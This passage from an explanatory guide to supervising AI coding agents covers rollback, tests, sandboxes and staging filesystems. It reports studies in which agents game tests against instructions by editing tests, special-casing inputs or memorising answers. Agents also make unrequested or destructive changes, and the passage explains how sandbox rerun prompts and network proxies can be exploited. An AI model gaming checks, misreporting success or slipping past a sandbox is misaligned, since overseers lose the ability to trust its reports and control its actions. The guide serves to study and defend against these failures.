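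*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records an agent's context and working folder together at each step. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier step and writes a short note about what went wrong. The system restores the files and context from that step, then adds the note.

Rewinding was tested on 82 long engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each attempt, the agent learned only which requirement it had failed first. An agent that kept repairing its current state finished 62.2% of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 33.7% with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Rewinding beat this with both models, and it also beat starting over with notes. The agent that kept repairing was the first to stop making progress.

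The experiment gives some support to returning to an earlier version, which the programmers in Kumar and colleagues' study seldom did. But the benchmark reported each failed requirement, so the agent didn't have to find the failures itself. The agent fixing the invoice would have had no reason to return to an earlier version, because it had no sign that the total was a cent short.

### What both leave out

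Version history doesn't cover **uncommitted work**, which is a common gap and the easiest to close. If a programmer has spent the morning on a page without committing it, an agent that runs `git restore` or a hard reset to undo its own changes also erases the programmer's work. Checkpoints may not help, since those in Claude Code record only changes made by the agent's editing tools. A user described this kind of loss in the forum thread *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*. Cursor's team replied that checkpoints use neither command and that the cause looked like a bug elsewhere in the program. The team expected the changes to be recoverable because `git stash` saves them. Committing before each run, even if the work is untidy, avoids the problem.

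**Untracked and ignored files** stay outside git's history. Projects list the files that git should ignore, usually those holding passwords or local settings, along with installed packages and generated output. Zhong and colleagues note that these are often the sensitive or large ones. Neither a diff nor a plain `git status` shows a change to an ignored file. Some checkpoint tools also skip the files on this list. Kilo, for instance, leaves out `.env`, where many projects keep their passwords.

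**Files outside the project** include the user's shell settings, access keys and software shared with other projects. Git doesn't record these unless someone has put the home folder under version control. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that 42% of the harm reached beyond the project.

**Databases and online services** hold their own state, so rolling the code back doesn't change them. It can make matters worse if the old code then runs against a database that the agent has already restructured. Zhuang and colleagues say that AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services either.

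**The history folder** is the gap people are least likely to think of. `.git`, which stores the version history, is an ordinary folder, and Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete or overwrite it. Deleting it leaves the current files but removes every older version on that machine, along with the log used to recover from a hard reset. An agent can also rewrite history with everyday git commands, for instance by folding its changes into the programmer's last commit, which replaces that commit with one that has a new identifier. Gemini CLI's snapshots are in the home folder, so they would survive the loss of `.git`, but an agent running with the user's permissions could delete them too.

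Pushing the commits to a server before the run protects them much better, as long as the agent doesn't have permission to rewrite the copy there. Zhong and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy, a filesystem that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

### Six actions in one run

Suppose the shop's programmer commits everything, then asks Claude Code, with auto-approve on, to convert the whole shop to two-decimal prices. The agent changes the invoice code with its editing tool and does the rest through shell commands. It deletes a settings file that it thinks is a leftover, then pushes its commit to the team's server. The next morning the programmer wants to undo all of it.

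| What the agent did | What git restores | What a Claude Code checkpoint restores | What neither restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a tracked file | The whole file | The whole file | Nothing is missing |
| Deleted an ignored settings file | Nothing | Nothing | The file and the passwords in it |
| Added a line to a shell settings file in the home folder | Nothing | Nothing | The old version of that file |
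| Installed a package | The tracked list of packages | Nothing | The installed files, and whatever the installer changed |
| Ran a database migration, a script that restructures stored data | Any tracked code that changed with it | Code that the editing tool changed | The data as it was |
| Pushed a commit to the shared server | The team's files, through a revert and a second push | Nothing on the server | Copies that others have already taken |

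Several of these are easy to repair by other means. The programmer can delete the extra line in the shell settings by hand, if someone notices it. The package manager can reinstall the old packages from the restored list, although the new package may have run an installation script that changed something else. The deleted settings file has to come from a backup or a colleague, although copying it somewhere safe before the run would have taken a few seconds.

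The migration is harder to undo. Say the shop sells screws at 0.0375 each, and the migration rounded stored prices to two decimals, so the price became 0.04. An order of 1,000 screws now costs 40.00 instead of 37.50. Many migrations come with a reverse script, but here the script can only widen the column again, which gives 0.0400. The old prices exist only in a database backup, and restoring the entire backup would erase the orders that customers placed overnight.

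A push can only be partly undone. Reverting the commit and pushing again corrects the shared code and leaves a clear record. It doesn't fix work that a colleague has already built on the bad commit, or undo the release if an automatic service put the new version live overnight. If the commit contained a password, the password stays in the history, because a revert doesn't remove the old commit.

The checkpoint fully restored only the invoice code, and that depended on how the agent edited it. If the agent had used `sed` there too, a rewind would have restored nothing in the table, while git's results would have been the same. A clean `git status` can also be misleading. After a hard reset to the starting commit, it reports a clean working tree even though the settings file is still missing, the home folder and installed packages are still changed, and the price of the screws is still 0.04.

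## Tests as the error detector: what they catch and what they miss

A saved version helps only if someone knows that something went wrong. In the invoice task, a failing test revealed the wrong total. How well tests reveal other mistakes depends on what they check, who wrote them and whether the agent could change them.

### What a test compares

A test runs a piece of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with a value that somebody wrote down as correct. If the two differ, the test fails. Suppose the shop wants to give 10% off when a customer orders 100 or more of an item, and the agent writes this function:

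```
def order_total(price, quantity):
    total = round(price, 2) * quantity
    if quantity > 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    return round(total, 2)
```

The shop has two tests for its pricing function. Ten brackets at 0.50 should cost 5.00, and 100 brackets should cost 45.00. The function gets the small order right but returns 50.00 for the large one, because `> 100` leaves out an order of exactly 100. The agent sees the failure and changes `>` to `>=`, and both tests pass.

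The function still has an error, because it rounds the unit price to whole cents before multiplying. The shop's screws cost 0.0375 each, so 1,000 of them should come to 33.75 after the discount, but the function returns 36.00. Neither test uses a price with a fraction of a cent, so neither fails. A pass means only that the results matched the expected values for the inputs somebody chose. If an expected value is wrong, a pass doesn't show that the result is correct even for that input.

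The agent can run the tests while it works and use each failure to correct itself. The user can run them again once the agent stops, in case the agent skipped some or misreported the result. Continuous integration runs them on the proposed change, usually on a separate machine, so it also exposes code that works only because of something installed on the programmer's computer. Earlier runs catch errors sooner. But every run uses the same expected values, so a third run of the shop's two tests would miss the screws just as the first did.

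### How much a test suite would notice

Teams often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. The shop's two tests run every line of `order_total`, so its coverage is 100%, but the screws still cost too much. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) calls coverage "easily fooled" because it shows that code ran, not how well the tests checked the result.

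Mutation testing measures the checking itself. A tool plants small faults in the program, one at a time, and runs the tests against each altered copy. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that make at least one test fail. If the tool plants 200 faults and the tests detect 130, the score is 130/200, or 65%. Here are four faults a tool might plant in the corrected version of `order_total`:

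| Planted fault | Result of the two tests |
|---|---|
| `quantity >= 100` becomes `quantity > 100` | Detected: 100 brackets cost 50.00 |
| `0.9` becomes `0.8` | Detected: 100 brackets cost 40.00 |
| `round(price, 2)` becomes `round(price, 3)` | Not detected |
| `round(total, 2)` becomes `round(total, 3)` | Not detected |

The mutation score is 50%, although coverage was 100%. The undetected faults also show that the suite is missing a test with a price that includes a fraction of a cent. If the programmer adds a test that 1,000 screws cost 33.75, it fails on the agent's code.

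The mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults that make a test fail, should be a better predictor than line coverage of whether tests will catch later errors. A planted fault counts as caught only if a test fails because of it, which is also what must happen when a future edit breaks something. Line coverage counts every line the tests run, even if no test checks the result.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, checked whether these scores predict how well tests detect real bugs. They had 11 language models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained a bug. When they compared the models with one another, mutation score and branch coverage, which counts whether the tests take each fork in the code both ways, each had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of real bugs detected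 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation for the share of lines run was 0.62. But when they compared test suites from the same model, none of these measures predicted much.

Those figures come from tests written for the correct version of each method. When the models were given the buggy version, coverage no longer indicated whether their tests would expose the bug. Mutation testing doesn't apply there, because it needs tests that pass to begin with, and a test that exposes the bug fails. This is a problem for anyone checking an agent's work, since any fault the agent introduced is already in the code when the checking starts. In the screws example, the undetected fault led the programmer to the real one only because the programmer took 33.75 from the price list and not from the function.

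### Which errors tests can show

Tests are good at showing that something stopped working, but much worse at showing that the agent did the wrong thing, or did too much, in a program that still runs.

| Agent's error | Example in the shop | Would the test suite show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The invoice page no longer opens | Yes, if any test opens the page |
| Regression, where something that used to work breaks | The tax is a cent short | Yes, if an older test checks the total |
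| Misread request | The discount starts at a total of 100.00 instead of 100 items | Rarely, and not if the agent's own tests share the misreading |
| Unrequested change | An empty order now costs 0.00 where it used to raise an error | Only if a test covers empty orders |
| Weak security | A customer can open someone else's invoice by changing the number in the web address | Only if someone wrote a test that tries this |
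| Wasted resources | The page loads every order in the database to show one | Rarely, because the test database holds only a few orders |
| Damage outside the code | The agent rounds the prices in the live database | No, if the tests use their own database |

Failing checks stop some visible errors. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub, of which projects merged 71%. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. For a pull request with a 71% chance of being merged, that corresponds to a drop to about 68%, so a single failed check often doesn't prevent a merge.

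Ehsani and colleagues also read a random sample of 600 rejected pull requests, 562 of which were still online. In 99 of them the agent's changes had failed automated builds or tests, by far the most common fault in the code itself. Reviewers found another 34 incorrect or incomplete, but that low count isn't very reassuring, because no person had meaningfully reviewed 228 of the pull requests. Tests couldn't have flagged the 142 that duplicated other work or the 24 that added features nobody wanted.

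The best evidence on unrequested changes is in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026). Goel, Steenhoek and Hu took 7,660 patches (sets of code changes) that 18 models had written and that had passed the tests for their tasks. They undid each block of changed lines separately, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, an average of 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded. Of the unneeded blocks they could examine further, 89% changed how the program behaved, for example by raising or hiding an error on similar inputs. The tests pass with or without such a block, so they can't show whether it does harm.

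Agents may be no worse than people here, since about 14% of the code blocks in the human developers' patches were unneeded by the same measure. The ranking reversed under a second standard that also compared each block's behaviour with the developers' fix, with agents doing worse by 4.5 percentage points. Agents' patches also changed a median of 2.33 times as many lines, but on this benchmark most of the extra edits were tests and documentation.

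Existing tests can also miss the removal of needed code. Goel and colleagues tried to clean up patches by deleting every block whose removal caused no failures in the agent's own tests or the project's regression tests. More than half of the deleted blocks were needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer passed the task's tests.

Wasted resources are hard to test for because a slow program and a fast one give the same answers. For *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), Qi, Li and colleagues collected 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to fix performance problems. Only 11% included a test or benchmark of speed or resource use. The researchers reran 30 merged fixes that had changed a test. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of the claim, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs no test covered.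 The projects therefore merged many performance fixes that no one had shown to work.

### Patches that pass and that maintainers would reject

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, expect more of a patch than passing tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difference. METR asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests as they would in real life. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

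Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided the AI acceptance rates by that baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and their scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automated ones.

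Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, which tests aren't meant to check. In other cases, the maintainer found that the patch broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, even though it had passed the tests.

These results probably overstate the problem for someone supervising an agent today. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each agent also had only one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, and a programmer who asks for corrections would end up with more acceptable patches. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the agents look better.

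Stricter automatic checks also find faults that the original tests missed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used generated tests to find inputs on which an AI patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. On average, 82.7% of the patches flagged as suspicious had passed the developers' complete test suites. Not all of these were wrong, since a difference in behaviour isn't always an error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar effort in which strengthened test suites rejected 19.71% of patches that had passed before, and the top score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

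Tests can also reject good work. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the tests in a pull request are sometimes too strict because their author wrote them to confirm one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. When a test fails, someone therefore still has to work out whether the code or the test is wrong.

### When the agent writes the tests

Agents now write many of the tests that check their work. In the SWE-bench Verified runs that Goel and colleagues studied, 81.5% of patches edited a test file. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests across 391 Java projects. Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, pull requests with agent involvement were more likely than others to add tests and less likely to modify or delete existing ones.

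So there is little sign that agents routinely delete tests in work that projects accept. But reviewers may have reversed some deletions before the merge, and those would not show up in this comparison.

The agent's tests can repeat the agent's mistake. In one of Zhao, Zhou and Cohen's examples, a Java method should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even when the program stores them as different types. The buggy version returned "not equal" for the text "abc" stored in two ways. A model given this version wrote a test that required "not equal", but the same model wrote a test that required "equal" when given the correct version. An agent that writes a test for `order_total` by looking at the function could likewise record 36.00 as the right price for 1,000 screws. The test would pass until someone corrected the function, and then it would fail.

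Even so, agents' tests are worth having. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 faults in finished patches. The tests that the agents had added caught 68.1% of them, the existing regression tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the benchmark's own tests for the task caught 77.1%. The agents' tests also caught 102 faults that the benchmark's tests missed. But they caught 73.2% of the faults in needed code and only 31.2% of those in unneeded code. Agents' tests are therefore weakest on changes that nobody asked for and that a user is least likely to check.

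Planted faults give a favourable measure of the tests, because the tool alters code that already works. The agents wrote most of these tests after the fix, and few of their records show a test failing before passing. A test that has never failed might pass whether or not the bug is present. A programmer can check by temporarily restoring the old code and running the new test, which should then fail.

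Some agent tests also replace real components with mocks, which are stand-ins such as a fake payment service that always accepts the card. Mocks make tests quick and repeatable, but a test with a fake payment service can't show whether the shop works with the real one. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that coding agents are more likely than other contributors to add mocks.

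Agents' tests don't reach all the new code either. Dipongkor and colleagues, cited by Milanese and colleagues, studied 4,882 agent pull requests in Java and Python. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the new lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. Where agents changed both code and tests, their tests raised this share in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. In another study cited by Milanese and colleagues, agents could repair failing tests but did worst with outdated tests that still passed, since nothing prompted them to look.

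### When the agent satisfies the tests without doing the task

An agent that can see the tests can also make them pass in ways that defeat their purpose. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting how the work is measured. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured it in *ImpossibleBench* by altering tests to contradict the written task, for example by expecting a count of 3 where the task implied 2. They told the agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

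OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks built from SWE-bench when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained programming problems with one wrong expected value, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents cheated by editing the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer. One GPT-5 solution matched two conflicting expectations by creating a value that counted as equal to any text. Another agent's code counted calls to a function and returned a different answer the second time.

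A changed test is easy to see in the diff if the user reads that part. Code that special-cases one input is harder to spot, and a reader may mistake it for a legitimate exception.

The 76% applies only when a test is wrong. Tests usually aren't, but ordinary work can make them wrong. When the shop changes its discount rule, the old tests still check for the old prices, and the agent has to decide whether to update the tests, keep the old behaviour or ask.

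Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RepoRescue*, found that agents edited tests even on tasks that agents could often solve without doing so. They gave agents 193 older Python projects that no longer worked with current software, and told them to repair the code without editing the tests. Five systems got the full test suite to pass in 36.8% to 51.8% of projects. The researchers then removed all edits to test files from the patches and ran the suites again. The pass rates of the four systems built on Claude Code, each with a different model, fell to between 19.7% and 24.4%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, working in Codex, still passed in 49.7% of projects. For the Claude Code systems, about half or more of the apparent successes had depended on the forbidden edits.

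Even without such edits, a project could pass its tests and still not work. Lin and colleagues tried out 34 abandoned projects whose original tests passed after the repair, and only 22 worked in realistic use.

Visible tests also become a poorer guide as projects grow. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests for each feature separately, but not the tests that combined those features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test requires both in a single query.

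In *SpecBench*, nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests were often far worse. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. In an extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. *SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking, but an agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would leave the same gap. A user who relies on the visible tests can't tell the two apart.

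Among newer models, cheating varies with the model and the instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) repeated the impossible-task design in November 2026. One of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, raised the number of cases with cheating from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and even after seeing a teammate cheat successfully, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These were single programming problems, where GPT-5 had also rarely cheated, so the results don't show how the newer models would behave in a large project. They suggest that telling an agent to "make the tests pass" is worse than describing what the program should do.

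### Keeping the tests independent

People who rely on tests can argue that most of these failures come from letting the agent control the tests used to check its work, and the evidence partly supports them. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but it also made agents worse at ordinary tasks because they could no longer learn from failures. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their ordinary performance. This reduced cheating most in models that cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop special-casing.

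Blocking test edits can also lead an agent to fix the code itself. When Lin and colleagues blocked the edits while the agent was running, the Kimi model repaired 41.5% of the projects. When the instructions merely forbade the edits, no Claude Code system repaired more than 24.4% through code changes alone. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini found that letting agents stop and flag a task for a person reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, though it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

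In the study by Goel and colleagues, the best detector of planted faults was a set of tests that someone other than the agent had written for that particular change. The existing regression tests were also independent of the agent, but they caught fewer faults than the agent's own tests did. They predated the change, so they often didn't check its behavior.

A second model can review the code instead, with mixed results. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude models looking for cheats caught 86 to 89% of them on the short problems but only 42 to 65% on the larger ones. One reviewer accepted code that did the opposite of the task because the agent had described it as "backward compatibility". In Vaid's experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 172 agents then saw a cheat in the team's shared record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of them cheated too.

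Asking the agent to review its own work is a weaker check. When Goel and colleagues asked models to justify each part of their own patch and drop what they couldn't defend, the models found only 35.5% of the unneeded code.

A programmer working alone can use version history to run an easier version of the check that Lin and colleagues used. After the agent finishes, the programmer restores the test files from the starting commit and reruns the suite. If the suite passed with the agent's version of the tests but fails with the originals, the agent's success depended on changing the tests. Sometimes that is legitimate, as when the request was to change the discount, and the programmer then has only those few test edits to read.

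## Sandboxes and staged changes: limiting and holding back effects

Restoring the original test files shows whether an agent changed the tests. It doesn't bring back the shop's deleted settings file or remove the extra line from the programmer's shell settings, because git never held either of them. Sandboxes and staging can prevent damage of that kind. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, while staging lets the agent change files but keeps the changes apart from the real files until a person accepts them. (This differs from staging in git, where the changes are already in the real files.)

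When an agent runs in a sandbox, the programmer only has to decide about commands that need to cross its boundary. Staging lets the programmer make one decision about all the file changes at the end, instead of approving them while the agent works.

### How coding tools build their sandboxes

A permission rule that forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, checks the text of a command, so it misses a Python script that deletes the same file. The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits while a command runs, however the command is worded. According to Anthropic, shell commands in Claude Code's sandbox, and every process they start, can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. With the "auto-allow" setting, sandboxed commands run without an approval prompt.

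The commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each server's name against a list of allowed ones. The list starts empty, and each new server needs approval from the user or, in auto mode, from the automated check. By default the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so if the programmer allows `github.com` to let the agent download a library, the agent could also upload the shop's customer list to a stranger's project there.

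Claude Code's sandbox restricts reading much less than writing. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost every file on the computer, including files that hold passwords, unless the user blocks access to them. The user can also mask a password, so that the command sees a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to servers the user has allowed.

Cursor's *Run Modes* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describe similar sandboxes with different defaults. The Codex column is current as of May 2026.

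| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes, in the recommended mode | Yes |
| Network access | Each new server needs approval | A built-in list of package and developer sites | Off |
| Git's history folder | Only its settings and automatic scripts are protected | Only its settings and automatic scripts are protected | Read-only |
| When the sandbox blocks a command | The agent can ask to rerun it outside | The agent can rerun it outside after an automated check | Codex asks for approval to run it outside |

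Codex's read-only rule stops an agent from deleting the project's version history from inside the sandbox. But committing writes to the folder that holds this history, so the agent needs approval to commit. Codex also checks whether a project is under version control, and recommends a mode without editing if it isn't. OpenAI evidently relies on git to protect the files that the sandbox lets the agent edit.

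These sandboxes cover shell commands, but Claude Code's own editing tools and its connections to outside services run outside them, under permission rules. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore advises putting the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine for unattended work. A container has its own files, and the user chooses which folders to share with it. A virtual machine also runs its own operating system. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex uses containers in two phases. In the first, the container has network access and any passwords it needs to install packages. OpenAI then removes the passwords and, unless the user chooses otherwise, cuts off network access before the agent starts work.

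### When work doesn't fit inside

Many tools for checking an agent's work fail inside a sandbox. Anthropic's list of known problems in Claude Code includes Docker, which runs containers, and the JavaScript test runner Jest, which can hang unless the user changes an option. Most database clients can't connect even to an allowed server, because they ignore the proxy. If the shop's tests read prices from a database, they would fail with a network error even though the code was fine.

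Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports and found a poor fit between sandbox and task in 41 of them. Sandboxes had blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. People seldom post about a sandbox that works, so the count doesn't measure how common the problem is. In these reports, the tool tends to keep offering to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox, and some users then switch the sandbox off.

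When an agent asks to rerun a command outside the sandbox, the user gets another permission prompt at a time when they mostly want the command to work. In one of Zhong and colleagues' experiments, Codex tried 11 commands with hidden destructive effects, hit a sandbox restriction each time and asked to run the command outside. The prompt showed the command but not its destructive effect, such as deleting source files. Claude Code users don't see a prompt if one of their standing rules already allows the command, because the same rule approves a rerun outside the sandbox.

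Users can make narrower exceptions by giving a sandboxed command access to one more folder or server, or by letting one command, such as `docker compose`, always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that if an exempted command runs a script from the project, the agent can rewrite the script first. A strict setting forbids rerunning commands outside the sandbox. The programmer then has to run the database tests after the agent finishes, which suits after-the-fact checking but means the agent can't use test failures to correct its work.

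Even a sandbox that fits the work perfectly leaves the project folder open to damage. A sandboxed command can delete the shop's settings file, with its passwords, because the file is in that folder. Cursor has a separate protection that requires approval for deletions, but in the reports Zhong and colleagues studied, agents did harm slightly more often by overwriting files than by deleting them.

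### How YoloFS stages an agent's changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem, to hold back an agent's changes. The whole disk is visible to the agent's commands as usual, but every access passes through YoloFS.

When a command first writes to a file, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and changes the copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent and leaves the real one in place. Later commands read the changed copy and find the deleted file missing, so the agent can continue as if the changes were real. YoloFS records each change in a journal, along with what was there before. After every command, it marks a snapshot in the journal and gives the agent a list of what the command changed.

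Suppose the agent edits the shop's pricing code, leaves a scratch file behind and then tidies up carelessly:

| Step | What happens | Difference from the real files afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent edits `pricing.py` | `pricing.py` modified |
| 2 | It creates `scratch.txt` | `pricing.py` modified, `scratch.txt` created |
| 3 | It deletes `scratch.txt` and, by mistake, `.env`, which holds the passwords | `pricing.py` modified, `.env` deleted |
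| 4 | It sees `.env` in the list of changes and returns to the snapshot from step 2 | `pricing.py` modified, `scratch.txt` created |
| 5 | It deletes only `scratch.txt` | `pricing.py` modified |

To go back at step 4, YoloFS replays the journal up to the chosen snapshot and works out which version of each file belongs there. It keeps the record of step 3, so the agent could return to that state if going back was a mistake, and the programmer can later find out that the agent deleted the passwords.

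After the last step, the programmer sees only the net change, one modified file, and can accept it, discard it or leave it staged. YoloFS lets only the programmer decide, so the agent can't accept its own work.

File reads need different treatment because they can't be undone. By default, YoloFS asks before a command opens files in the user's home folder. Suppose the agent builds a project that contains a malicious library, and the library tries to read the programmer's access key. An ordinary permission prompt would show a harmless-looking build command, whereas YoloFS pauses the program and asks about the key file. The programmer can refuse once or permanently, and YoloFS refuses if nobody answers in time.

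YoloFS slows the work very little. In a test that involved building the Linux kernel, it took about as long as an ordinary filesystem, plus 3.5 seconds to accept more than 100,000 changed files.

### Whether anyone notices the damage

The 11 commands that Codex asked to run outside its sandbox came from a test of whether agents notice hidden damage. Each command looked routine but also did something destructive, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. In some tasks the agent could have discovered the destructive step by reading a short script, and in others the command was a compiled program. When Zhong and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it took the compiled program apart and asked the user before running it.

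With YoloFS, Claude Code undid the damage itself in 8 of the 11 tasks without being told to look for it. It accepted the damage in the other three. One script copied the source code to a new place and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal for a deployment. An installer replaced the project's settings and passwords with default values, and the agent judged the new values safe. The third command was described as a fix for settings files but reset them. In all three, the damage looked like part of the job, as the rounding change did in the invoice task.

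YoloFS kept those three changes staged, so a user could still have rejected them. But no users took part, so the test can't show whether they would have. The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code. Both agent and user could more easily miss a deleted folder in a list of thousands of changes than in a list of three.

Zhong and colleagues also gave the agents 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS compared with 0.9 without it. Codex with its ordinary sandbox also needed 0.4 and succeeded every time, so YoloFS did not interrupt users less often than a sandbox. Its prompts were easier to judge, though, because each concerned one file or folder, while Codex's prompts contained commands of up to 330 characters. The tasks did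 not include builds or test runs, where users reported trouble with sandboxes.

### Accepting only some of the changes

*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler tool. A user types `try` in front of any command, and the tool collects the command's file changes in a separate folder and lists them. In one example, a language model wrote a script to clean up a folder, but the script would delete everything the user could write to if it was run from certain places. Under `try`, the user sees `/home` and `/etc` listed as deleted and can discard the changes.

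With YoloFS, the user accepts or discards a whole session, but `try` lets them keep part of the result. One person trained a machine learning model and kept only the best of the saved versions. A user can also run a second command on top of changes they haven't accepted yet, so the shop's programmer could open the new invoice page while the real shop still runs the old code.

Test results may not hold if the programmer keeps only some of the agent's changes. Suppose the agent changes both the discount code and the tax code that depends on it, and the tests pass. If the programmer accepts only the discount change, the shop runs the new discount code with the old tax code, a combination nobody has tested. `try` warns about changes that can't be applied consistently, such as a new file whose folder the user left out, but it doesn't detect that one piece of code depends on another.

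`try` doesn't prompt the user when a command reads a file, so the user has to list in advance any files to hide. Lamprou and colleagues designed it to guard against accidents, not malicious programs written to evade it. In their 25 benchmarks, applying the collected changes gave the same result as running the command normally.

Their evidence on how people use `try` is anecdotal. Several students ran whole agent sessions under it and inspected the changes before accepting them. Users often discarded a result because a command had written outside the expected folder or changed more files than expected. A list of file names is enough to reveal both problems, but it would not reveal the rounding bug, because only the file that the programmer expected to change was changed.

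### Returning the agent to an earlier state as well

AgentRewind, the system Zhuang and colleagues built to return an agent's context and working folder to an earlier step, doesn't stage anything. Commands change the real folder at once, and the agent decides when to go back. With GPT-5.4, it finished 87.8% of the 82 engineering tasks. Zhuang and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time. The table also includes the agent that kept repairing its current state:

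| What the system did | Tasks finished |
|---|---|
| Restored files and context, and added a note about the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Left the context as it was | 65.9% |
| Never went back and kept repairing | 62.2% |
| Left out the note | 51.2% |
| Left the files as they were | 43.9% |

Restoring the agent's context without restoring the files was worse than not rolling back at all. The agent then works from a conversation that predates the mistake, while the mistake is still on the disk. Rewinding in Claude Code can create the same mismatch if the mistake came from a shell command.

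One task shows why the agent shouldn't just start over either. The agent had to repair an astronomy library and then catalogue a set of files, including six that were broken on purpose and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong option, which overwrote the six files with valid ones. The agent that tried to repair the damage made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. The agent that restarted got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library, and failed after 26 restarts. AgentRewind restored the state from just before the catalogue program ran, which kept the library repairs, and the agent finished the task.

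### What still gets through

If the agent that converted the shop to two-decimal prices had worked entirely through shell commands, a sandbox and a staging system would have dealt with its six actions quite differently:

| What the agent did | Claude Code's sandbox with default rules | YoloFS |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a tracked file | Allows it | Stages the change |
| Deleted the ignored settings file | Allows it | Stages the deletion |
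| Added a line to the shell settings in the home folder | Blocks it | Asks, then stages the change |
| Installed a package | Requires approval for the download site, then allows it inside the project | Stages the new files, but the download goes ahead |
| Ran a migration on the database server | Usually blocks the connection | Lets it through |
| Pushed a commit | Requires approval for the server | Lets it through |

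Someone still has to read the staged changes. Installing one package can add thousands of files, so the deleted settings file would be one line in a very long list. Lamprou and colleagues found that the number of changes could overwhelm users, so they added a tool that uses a language model to summarise them, most important first. Users then depend on that model to judge importance. They could also have the agent install packages in a separate run, accept those files, and then review a short list of its other changes.

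One risk of delaying the review is that the programmer may edit the same file in the meantime. When they accept a change, `try` and YoloFS replace the real file with the agent's version, and the programmer's edits are lost unless git or a backup has a copy.

Neither system holds back anything sent over the network. A file change can wait because the program can carry on with a copy. A program that contacts a server usually needs a reply before it can continue, and the server can't reply until it receives the message. A tool can therefore block or allow the connection, but can't easily stage it like a file change. `try` can turn off network access, and YoloFS doesn't control it. If the programmer discards the whole staged session the next morning, the files on their machine are as they were before the run, but the agent's commit is still on the team's server and the rounded prices are still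 in the database.

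## When errors come to light in real projects

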